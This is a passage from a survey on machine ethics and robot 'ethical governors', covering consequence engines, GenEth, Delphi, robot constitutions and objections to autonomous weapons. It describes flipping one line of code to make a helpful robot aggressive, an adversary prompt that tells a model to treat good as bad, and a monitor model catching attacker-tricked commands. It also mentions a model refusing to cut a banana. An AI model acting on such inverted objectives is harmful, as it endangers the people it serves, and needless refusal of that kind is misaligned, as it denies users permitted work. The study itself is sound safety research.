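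In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a set of workshop slides, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it. They called this "just as bad", a move "from indecision to uni-decision". Sticking to the first decision would surely have been better in this experiment, because the robot would have had time to save one H-robot. The objection makes more sense outside the laboratory. The first person might stop on their own, and a robot that could not reconsider would keep heading towards them while the second person fell.

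### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, developed the idea further on humanoid NAO robots. Most robot controllers have three levels, which set goals, divide them into tasks and turn the tasks into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield add an *ethical layer* that can check proposals from any of these levels. Like Arkin, they keep this layer separate from the controller, but it runs simulations, whereas his governor tests logical statements. They intend simulation to supplement logic rather than replace it.

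The robot had to follow all three of Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The layer predicted how far each agent would end up from a dangerous spot and converted the distance, *d* metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, nothing else affects the action's score. Above 0.75, the score depends only on the robot's own safety and on whether it is obeying an order. The formula gives 0.75 at a distance of about 36 centimetres, so in effect the human counts as in danger only within that distance. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the curve's parameters arbitrarily and report that other values produce similar behaviour.

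They ran four experiments of five trials each. When nobody was in danger and nobody had given an order, the ethical robot abandoned a dangerous destination for a safe one. When the robot standing in for the human ordered it to the dangerous place, it went. When the stand-in headed for danger itself, the ethical robot intercepted it, and came closer to the danger than the stand-in did. In the last experiment, the ethical robot had an order to go elsewhere, but it made the rescue first and then carried out the order.

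To reduce dithering, the layer also enforced the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that small amounts of noise would not make the robot switch. This margin does not seem to have been enough. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes five trials in which a NAO robot faced two others in danger. In three, it set off towards one and then changed course for the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and says it ran the same code as in the single rescues, so the margin was presumably in place. The steepness of the safety curve may be part of the problem, since near its middle a difference of 0.2 corresponds to only about 8 centimetres in where somebody is predicted to end up.

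### How good the predictions have to be

Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that the method works "providing the robot can sense the world sufficiently well". In these experiments the tracking system did the sensing, and the human stand-ins were easy to predict. The ethical layer modelled a human as someone who walks in a straight line to a destination, stops within half a metre of the robot, is safer further from the danger, and prefers the robot to follow orders. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that a good enough model of people may be the hardest part to build, but argue that it only has to be as detailed as the robot's job requires.

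Two of Winfield's other experiments suggest where simple models stop working. In one, an e-puck with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five moving robots that had no such engine. It treated each of them as an object that would continue in a straight line unless something got in its way. The e-puck travelled slightly farther with the engine, but the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero. In the other experiment, two robots with engines approached each other head on. They passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would continue straight ahead, so both turned the same way and kept moving into each other's path, as people sometimes do on pavements, before getting past.

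People resemble the second kind of robot more than the first. They watch a machine and react to it, which a model that assumes they walk in straight lines leaves out. They also sometimes approach a hazard on purpose, as an engineer sent to repair the hole would. In a variant of the rescue experiment, the robot called out "danger!" If the other robot answered "ok, understood", the engine reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it continue. Without such an exchange, a robot that puts human safety first will get in the way of anyone with a good reason to take a risk.

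### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, asked how hard it would be to turn an ethical robot against the person it is supposed to help. They based the test on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots stood in an arena with two large buttons on the floor. One played the human and headed for a button without knowing which was correct. The other acted as its assistant and knew the correct button. The assistant could go to either button, point at either one, or do nothing, and the human would always follow its advice.

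About once a second, the ethical layer predicted where each action would leave both robots. It worked out a value for the human, q_h, and one for the assistant, q_e, which were higher the further each ended up from the wrong button. A single line of code then combined them into the overall score, q. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line:

| Line of code | Type of robot | What the assistant did |
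|---|---|---|
| q = q_h | Ethical | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| q = q_e | Competitive | Went to the correct button itself, blocking the human if necessary |
| q = −q_h | Aggressive | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

The researchers ran each case only three times, which is enough to show that the change works. They call the result "hardly surprising", because both helping and harming people depend on predicting what they will do and knowing what they want. The better a robot's model of people, the more harm a misplaced minus sign could cause.

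Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could happen. A manufacturer might hide self-serving behaviour in the code, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose. Or hackers might change the rules across a whole fleet of driverless cars, which they consider the most serious risk. Encryption would help. So would having each robot check its rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails. But they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risk raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Two years earlier, Winfield had believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

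Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that hackers can also attack a car that has no ethical layer, but they argue that an explicit layer makes the attack much easier because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. That seems right for their design, in which the layer picks the winning action. It applies less to a governor that can only veto. If an attacker deletes a prohibition from Arkin's governor, the robot loses a protection, but the control software still has to propose something harmful. A layer that picks actions can send a robot to rescue someone, which a pure veto cannot do, and this same ability makes the robot dangerous when its rules are reversed.

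### Penalties and prohibitions

The dithering robot is a good example of what *Mechanical Conscience* objects to in existing governors. Each half-second decision was defensible, but in 14 runs the sequence saved nobody. The paper's alternative gives every norm a function that is negative when the system violates it, and more negative the worse the violation. The total violation at any moment, Ψ, is the sum of the sizes of these violations, weighted by importance. The system then looks for the course of action with the best expected total of

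reward − β × Ψ

over all the steps up to some horizon, with later steps discounted. β sets how much norms matter compared with the task. A running total of Ψ, which the paper calls "mechanical guilt", lets people monitor how a system is doing over time. Unlike Arkin's "guilt", this total counts every violation, expected or not.

For use on a running system, the paper reduces this to a filter that corrects one action at a time. If the controller proposes u_base, the filter replaces it with the action u that minimises

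(u − u_base)² + η × Ψ(u)

The first term penalizes interference with the controller, the second penalizes norm violations, and η sets their relative weight.

Suppose a robot's controller proposes a speed of 2 where the limit is 1, so that Ψ(u) = max(0, u − 1). The filter minimizes the squared change in speed plus ηΨ(u). With η = 1, this sum is 0 + 1 = 1 if the speed stays at 2, 1 + 0 = 1 if it drops to 1, and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 if it drops to 1.5. Since 0.75 is the lowest possible value, the filter returns 1.5, which still breaks the limit even though the filter is working as designed.

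Above the limit, the cost is lowest at u = 2 − η/2. This reaches 1 when η = 2, and any higher η also gives 1, because below the limit there is no violation to reduce and slowing further only adds cost. A strong enough penalty therefore has the same effect as a prohibition in this case, but how strong it has to be depends on what the controller proposes. The filter never changes the speed by more than η/2, so if the controller proposes 5, a filter with η = 2 returns 4, and bringing the speed down to 1 would take an η of at least 8. A fixed penalty therefore allows the largest violations when the controller's proposals are worst, whereas a prohibition would return 1 every time.

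The paper describes the filter as intervening only as much as "is necessary to restore normative acceptability", but with a weak penalty it intervenes less than that. The paper proves that raising β never increases the expected guilt, but not that the guilt reaches zero. In its main simulation, four agents crossed a shared space on the way to their own goals, over 200 episodes. With no filter, agents were too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that considered each agent separately reduced this only to 17.9%. One that also penalised closeness between pairs of agents, and deadlock in the group, made near-collisions much rarer but did not rule them out. Agents were too close in 2.4% of time steps, while the share of tasks completed fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

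Whether this matters depends on the norm. The paper addresses norms such as fairness and privacy, which are hard to state as strict limits and which a system can respect to varying degrees. A penalty also lets a system choose when every option breaks some rule. In the pavement case, a strict ban on collisions would have left the person to fall, while scoring let the robot choose the lesser harm. For a rule that no benefit should outweigh, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, a designer has to set η high enough for the worst action the controller could propose, or remove the rule from the sum and enforce it separately.

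## The view that norms should be learned from cases and data

Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine depend on norms that people wrote. Someone had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark, or that a low-speed collision scores 4 out of 10. Other researchers want machines to learn norms as well as facts, and to learn the norms from people's judgements about particular cases.

The main argument for learning norms from cases is that people seem to be better at judging cases than at stating principles. Principles that sound right separately often conflict in practice. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings. It is wrong to lie and wrong to hurt people you love, and neither rule determines which takes priority. They compare hand-written ethics to early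 AI research that tried to express intelligence as logical rules. The resulting systems failed on the variety of real inputs, while systems that learned from examples succeeded. They also argue that learning gives researchers' own values less influence, because anyone who writes principles must first choose which ones to consider.

Hand-written rules also miss exceptions, because designers cannot foresee every situation. Michael and Susan Anderson argue in Scientific American that responding by barring robots from every ethically doubtful action would also stop them from doing a lot of good.

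Charisi and colleagues call a design "top-down" if it starts from a chosen set of ethical rules, and "bottom-up" if the machine learns right from wrong without following any one theory. They take both terms from Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit. In a hybrid, the machine starts with rules or values and modifies them.

Calling a norm "learned" describes where it comes from, not the form it takes. GenEth, the Andersons' program, learns from cases and produces a few lines of logic. Delphi, a language model, stores what it learns in billions of parameters, and Google DeepMind's robot constitutions are lists of English sentences. The form determines whether anyone can find and correct a mistake.

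### GenEth

In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a program that works out an ethical principle through a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, picks the better one, and scores each action on the duties involved, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for a rule about the differences.

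A companion paper, also called *GENETH*, works through the example of a system that reminds a patient to take medication. The patient does not take it, and the system must either notify an overseer or leave the matter alone. This table shows four cases, with the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying:

| Case | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
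| Missing the dose will harm the patient | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The dose would bring a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | Don't notify |
| The dose would bring a considerable benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | 0 | Notify |
| The benefit is small, but the patient does not respond at all | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Notify |

The ethicist built up these four duties over several cases. When the second case came up, the program had only harm and benefit. Notifying scored better on benefit and no worse on harm, yet the ethicist preferred not to notify. The program therefore prompted for a missing consideration, and the ethicist added respect for autonomy. The third case at first had the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit. The fourth case produced another contradiction, which the ethicist resolved by adding a duty to maintain interaction with the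 patient.

To find the rule, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples. It begins with a rule so loose that any action counts as preferable to any other. Swapping the two actions in each case gives a wrong answer that the rule must reject. The program gradually raises the minimum difference that the rule requires for each duty until it rejects all the wrong answers. If this also rejects a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. For the four cases above, one action ends up preferable to the other if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences in its favour:

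- avoiding harm ≥ 1
- interaction ≥ 1
- benefit ≥ 3
- avoiding harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 and interaction ≥ −1

In the second case, notifying fails every condition. Its advantage of 2 on benefit is less than 3, and its −2 on autonomy rules out the last condition. Not notifying has −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy, which satisfies the last condition, so the system does not notify the overseer. Under these rules, the system notifies the overseer to prevent harm, to secure a considerable benefit or because the patient has stopped responding, and otherwise respects the patient's refusal.

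The rule is short enough to read, and an inspector can trace each clause back to the cases behind it. But it fits those cases better than it fits new ones. Suppose a drug would bring considerable benefit and also do some harm, so that notifying scores +4 on benefit and −2 on avoiding harm. Notifying then satisfies the third condition and not notifying satisfies the first, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. None of the four cases set harm against benefit, so they can't settle which action is right. The Andersons call the rule's verdicts on untested cases provisional, and an ethicist could add this case and run the program again, but a robot caring for the patient would have to act before then.

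To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The Andersons expect to raise agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might be fair, but it would make the test easier than real use, where a robot has to identify the relevant features itself. They leave it to other parts of the system to estimate the probability that a score is correct.

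The scores are also open to dispute. Hooker and Kim (2018) argue in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that notifying the overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy. On their account, an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the patient plans to do, and notifying an overseer does not interfere unless the patient loses some privilege as a result. If they are right, the −2 for autonomy in the second case should be 0. Both actions then satisfy the last condition, and the rule no longer favours leaving the patient alone.

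Hooker and Kim also doubt that intuitions are good training data. They cite evidence that irrelevant details sway people's moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists are not much better. In another objection, they imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please ten thousand shareholders. To rule this out, they say, the Andersons would have to score the manager's loss of autonomy at −10,001. This arithmetic does not quite apply, because GenEth's rule compares each duty with a minimum and never adds the scores together. But their concern still holds, because the rule's third condition lets a considerable benefit override a loss of autonomy of any size.

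### Delphi

GenEth needs an ethicist to score every case, so it learns from very few. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released to the public in October 2021, learned from far more. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Users type in a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It gives "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Delphi makes these distinctions without anyone having written a rule about bears or an exception for children in danger.

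On situations held back from training, Delphi's answers matched those of the human annotators 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4, which scored 79.5%, and concluded that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgements. Part of the gap between Delphi and GPT-3 may have arisen because GPT-3 was unfamiliar with the task, since its score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples. All these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a specialised model would still have an advantage.

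Delphi also handled context fairly well. The team wrote 259 situations that added details to simpler ones, such as skipping work because you are sick or because you feel lazy. When a detail made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount.

Delphi often made mistakes that few people would make. The public demonstration drew millions of queries, and users soon found answers that were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers noted that it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running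 a red light because you are in a hurry. Delphi, whose annotators were mostly educated, white Americans, also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall, but about 6% for statements about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. A system's error rate can therefore be low on average but much higher for particular people, including some who would be especially likely to depend on a public service that used it.

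### Adding principles to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues think that learning from the public is not enough. They base their approach on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could do ethics by looking for patterns in many people's judgements. He later accepted that people can share prejudices, and argued that judgements and principles of justice should be used to correct each other, a process called *reflective equilibrium*. The team meant Delphi to supply the judgements, and tried two ways of adding the principles.

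The simpler one, Delphi+, adds training data on topics where users had found mistakes, many of them about social justice. Crowdworkers supplied the new judgements, but the researchers chose the topics. Errors on the human rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Rewording the test reduced errors more. When the team wrote that each group "should have" a right instead of "has" it, the original Delphi's errors fell to 0.2%, and Delphi+'s to 0.1%. "Has" can describe how the world is, so some of the original errors may reflect an ambiguous question more than prejudice. Even so, if a governor used such a model, its verdicts could depend on how another piece of software phrased the situation.

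The other version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit reasoning. It breaks a situation into parts, writes paraphrases, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It also applies ten coded moral principles based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then links all the verdicts in a graph with logical constraints, such as a requirement that two paraphrases get the same verdict. A solver looks for the set of verdicts that breaks the fewest constraints. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the graph includes a positive verdict on achieving a greater good, negative verdicts on mass genocide and its paraphrases, and a negative verdict from the principle against killing.

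This makes the reasoning visible, and an odd answer about one phrase is less likely to decide the outcome. But the solver treats all the verdicts as possibly mistaken, including those from the principles, and can discard whichever fit badly with the rest. The principles therefore lack the force of Arkin's prohibitions, any one of which blocks a strike, and a principle that must always hold would again need separate enforcement.

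### Robot constitutions

In Google DeepMind's approach, a model writes the norms in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of rules placed at the start of a model's prompt a "constitution". The model then checks whether an instruction to the robot would violate any of the rules.

The rules come from imagined dangerous scenes, each based on an ordinary photograph of a home or office taken by a robot or by a person wearing a camera. A model that handles both images and text suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in the new scene, along with a rule to prevent the bad ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living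 being". Another step merges thousands of these rules into one list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with rules already on it.

A model then *auto-amends* the constitution. It invents a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm instead. GenEth's ethicist handles contradictory cases in a similar way, but here a model provides both the counterexample and the remedy. People are supposed to review the result before a robot uses it.

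To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark (unrelated to the US defence programme of the same name). It includes questions about edited images, injuries based on US hospital records, and ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match human judgements of whether an instruction is undesirable. Each constitution also faced an "adversary" test, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it had one. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

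| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended 10 times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline comparison, 84.3% against 58.6%, makes constitutions look more useful than they were in ordinary conditions. A model without a constitution that follows the adversary prompt will get most answers wrong, because the prompt is an instruction to do so. In normal mode, the best constitution in the table scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution. That comparison is also imperfect because, without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which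 Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question than whether it broke a rule.

The gains also varied a lot. The 32 generated rules did worse in normal mode than no rules at all until the team amended them, while amending Asimov's laws made them worse. On the injury questions, a constitution of six generated rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from about 90% to 95%. That part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so the difference is about eight answers. The model is also several generations old, and a newer one might gain more or less from the same rules.

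The best constitution on average is also very long, at almost 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words. Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions because people can read and edit them, but few people would carefully check a list of rules as long as a book, and a robot would have to process it with every request. In normal mode, a rule of under 1,000 characters, amended once, scored slightly higher (88.8%). It was essentially an instruction to judge as a good person would. It did much worse under the adversary prompt (61.3%) because it relies on the model's own idea of a good person, so the longer constitutions mainly protect against a model whose values have gone wrong.

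Sermanet and colleagues sketch a full system in which a separate "safety brain" would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, acting as an ethical governor. They have not built the system, but they tested the checking step on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked a model into a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. A second copy of the model, with no constitution or special prompting, caught five of the seven. With some constitutions it caught all seven, but it also did so without a constitution when it was told to reason step by step and warned about tricks. Seven cases are too few to rank these methods, but much of the benefit seems to have come from having a second check, whatever rules it used.

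### When the norm is an estimate too

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to learning ethics this way at all. They point out that averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight that anyone can check. An average of moral opinions measures what people think. In parts of Europe, a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model that learned those views accurately would still be wrong. A similar model trained two centuries ago might well have rated slavery as acceptable. Societies corrected that view through argument, and a model's verdict leaves no room for argument.

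They also doubt that the training data is purely moral. Delphi calls it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is more health advice than ethical judgement. Much of the source text came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Neither problem would show up in Delphi's 92.8% score, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training data.

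Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's moral judgements and was never meant to determine moral truth, and that they released the data without endorsing every judgement in it. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that labels actions right or wrong prescribes behaviour, whatever its makers intend. The reply from Jiang and colleagues is enough when Delphi is used only to study what American crowdworkers think. But other researchers have used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In those games, as in a governor, its predictions determine what an agent may do, so it is no longer a defence to say that they only describe people's judgements.

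The Andersons have a better answer for their own method, which relies on ethicists rather than the public. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect agreement to be fairly common, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ over which duties matter, how far each action satisfies them, or how to weigh them. Hooker and Kim respond that a machine cannot always stay out of a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. The medication system, for example, has only two options, and one of them is to do nothing.

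A governor that learns its norms can also give the wrong verdict when all its facts are right, whereas one with a sound written rule goes wrong only when its facts are wrong. Suppose a governor describes situations correctly 95% of the time and its moral judgements match people's 92.8% of the time, as Delphi's did. If the errors are independent, the description and the judgement are both right in about 88% of cases. The robot-arm governor started from a plain description of each action, so its errors were about norms rather than facts.

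Errors in a learned norm are also harder to find in advance. Nobody can read Delphi's norms from its parameters, so testers have to give it situations and check its judgments. A high score on everyday situations is weak evidence about rare ones, such as committing genocide to create jobs. Constitutions avoid only part of this problem, because anyone can read the rules but a model still has to interpret them. In live tests, DeepMind's model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items.

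Defenders of learning can fairly reply that hand-written rules have error rates too, though usually nobody measures them. A rule that lacks an exception gives the wrong answer every time the exception comes up, however clearly it is written. Asimov's Three Laws conflicted with human judgement on about 15% of the ASIMOV benchmark in normal mode, a figure that could not have been calculated without a collection of judged cases. Such cases can therefore help even designers who want people to write every rule, by showing where the rules go wrong before a robot acts on them.

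## The case against leaving such decisions to a governor

The critics in this section think that some decisions, nearly always the decision to kill someone, should not be left to a governor at all. Some of their objections are about things machines do badly, and better technology could answer those. An objection based on poor sensors, for example, may no longer hold once the sensors improve. Other objections would apply even to a governor that never made a mistake.

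### An engine with an owner

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the name "governor" and calls the comparison with Watt's governor "dangerously misleading". A mill owner who fits Watt's governor wants it to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck the mill. An army that fits an ethical governor to a weapon may want to obey the law, but it also wants to win, and a limit that protects enemy civilians can stop an attack it would like to make. The army also writes the mission's rules, sets the certainty thresholds and decides who may override them. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the design Arkin proposed.

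He expanded on this in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (roughly, "we would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He says that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and that voters cannot hold them to account. Impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, which these officials do not want. The code is also secret, even though the enemy has an obvious interest in how the machine will treat them.

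Matthias takes his example from a set of rules from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets in enemy airspace, and as Matthias reads it, this includes any plane under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, such as an airliner. Arkin's governor would cope with this contradiction, since any prohibition that applies blocks a strike, whatever the obligations require. An airliner would be safe as long as the software recognised it as civilian. But by ranking prohibitions above obligations, the engineers would be settling a question that the people who wrote the rules had left open.

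The best reply to Matthias is that human soldiers are in much the same position. Armies write the rules of engagement, train the soldiers and decide whether to prosecute them, with the same mixed motives. The basic limits come from international law, and Arkin's design makes them hard to change. A written constraint is also easier to inspect than a soldier's intentions, provided the army allows the inspection.

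Matthias doubts that it will. He would want the whole program to be open to the public and democratically approved, with independent outsiders building the moral components. A government could arrange this, though no advance in technology would, so his objection is more to how armies would probably use governors than to the idea of one. Armies would also have a respectable reason to refuse this openness, because an enemy who knew exactly how close to a mosque a convoy must park to be safe from attack would park it there.

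### Refusing an order

Watt's governor corrects an engine that strays from a set speed. Matthias thinks this is a poor model of morality because it assumes that somebody has already decided what the right action is, and it leaves out conscience and dissent, which sometimes lead people to do the right thing by rejecting the standard they were given.

He answers Arkin's figures on soldiers' misconduct in the same way. He told Reisener and Lehr that some shoppers steal, but nobody concludes that only machines should go shopping. Soldiers also have a better side, which gets less attention because armies have little use for it. Some Germans under the Third Reich saved lives by refusing orders. Some soldiers in the Arab Spring would not fire on their fellow citizens, whereas he says armed robots would have fired.

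A governor protects against lapses in an army whose leaders mean to obey the law, but not against leaders who don't. Arkin can fairly answer that his governor exists to block forbidden strikes, whoever orders them, and it should block the violations that somebody foresaw and coded more reliably than a frightened or angry young soldier would. But its owner chooses which prohibitions to install, and a government that planned a massacre would delete them or buy robots without them. A soldier can refuse without anyone's permission, which makes conscience one of the few protections against such a government.

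It is hard to say which protection saves more lives, because Arkin's survey counts misconduct, Matthias offers anecdotes of refusal, and neither compares the two. Matthias admits that a machine might behave better than a person in war if enough conditions held. He thinks they don't hold in the real world, partly because dictatorships and terrorists would get hold of the same machines.

### Judgement and prediction

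Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, has been one of Arkin's main opponents. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) and elsewhere, he argues that robots lack the sensing and understanding to tell civilians from combatants. The legal definition of a civilian, someone who is not a combatant, is of little help to a programmer. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, gives the example of a mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third charging towards it.

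The example is a good one, but the robot's mistake is one of perception. A robot that could tell a toy from a rifle, and a frightened parent from an attacker, would hold fire. No software came close to this in 2012. Models that interpret images and text together have since made such a robot much easier to imagine, though an image from a cheap camera in smoke and dust contains much less information than a clear photograph.

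Better engineering is less likely to overcome Sharkey's argument about proportionality. He separates the "easy" problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm from the "hard" problem of deciding whether the attack is worth that harm at all. Arkin tries to solve the easy problem by having the system search through weapons and release positions. The hard problem has no measurable answer, so a machine can't learn to estimate it more accurately, and Sharkey thinks it needs the judgement of an experienced commander.

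In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that applying the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, takes interpretation, and that the law assumes a human will do the interpreting. He considers a killing arbitrary if no person has made that judgment, even if the victim was a lawful target. His argument draws on the idea of due process. A program that perfectly predicted a court's verdicts would not be giving anyone a trial. By the same reasoning, a governor that perfectly predicted a good commander's decisions would not be judging whether a killing was justified, so better predictions can't answer this objection.

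George Lucas, a military ethicist at the Naval Postgraduate School, thinks it is too much to require a machine to be ethical. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013). He says they need to be safe, reliable and programmed to conform to the law and the rules of engagement. He proposes an "Arkin test", which a machine passes if it demonstrably does at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. He adds that a lawful mission does not become unlawful just because reliable software has replaced the pilot.

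Lucas's view has the advantage of being testable. It also fits how armies already fight. Artillery crews shell positions without considering each person in them, and a soldier with half a second to react deliberates very little. Any deliberation happened earlier, when someone planned the attack or wrote the orders, and a governor's constraints could come from the same sort of deliberation. Asaro's best answer is probably that the artillery commander at least chose this target today, while whoever launches an autonomous drone chooses a kind of target and leaves the software to find one.

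Lucas's principle also has an exception for methods of war that are evil in themselves. Lucas acknowledges that Wendell Wallach has proposed putting lethal autonomous weapons in that category, along with rape and biological weapons. Someone who agrees with Wallach can therefore oppose these weapons without rejecting Lucas's principle.

### Killing for no reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would hold however much machines improved. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they suppose for the sake of argument that a robot chooses at least as well as a good human soldier. They then describe a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to murder its members. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills enemy soldiers, strictly within the laws of war. Most people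 would still be uneasy about sending him.

A robot that kills resembles a sociopath who follows the rules but gives no weight to the harm he causes. It does not hate anyone, so it has no bad reasons for killing, but it has no good ones either. If it matters that soldiers kill for the right reasons, something is wrong with every killing by a robot, however accurate its targeting.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that the robot's decisions are deficient in at least one respect, not how much that deficiency should matter. It seems unlikely to matter more than saving lives. If a governor halved the number of civilians killed, the people it spared would hardly prefer soldiers who had better motives but killed twice as many.

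A governor with written rules also has some moral reasons behind it. Whoever banned strikes on hospitals presumably did so because there are patients inside, and the governor puts that reason into effect. This reply is less convincing for a system like Delphi, because nobody wrote its norms with a reason in mind. Even with written rules, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that the rule's author was thinking about hospitals in general and never considered the people in the particular hospital at risk.

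### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which Arkin's responsibility advisor partly answers, starts from the principle that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be blamed for its wrongful deaths. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the system could behave unpredictably. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less the commander's orders explain what it did. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow considers no other candidate plausible and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

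The usual name for this problem, the *responsibility gap*, comes from a 2004 paper by Matthias about machines that learn. In his interview with Reisener and Lehr, he says that nobody may be to blame when a thoroughly tested self-driving car does something its programmers could not have foreseen, just as nobody is to blame when an earthquake destroys a building that met every regulation. For damage that money can repair, he suggests that the law hold the machine liable, much as it does companies, and that part of the value the machine produces pay for insurance. This would not work for criminal guilt, and he doesn't expect machines that could bear guilt in the near future.

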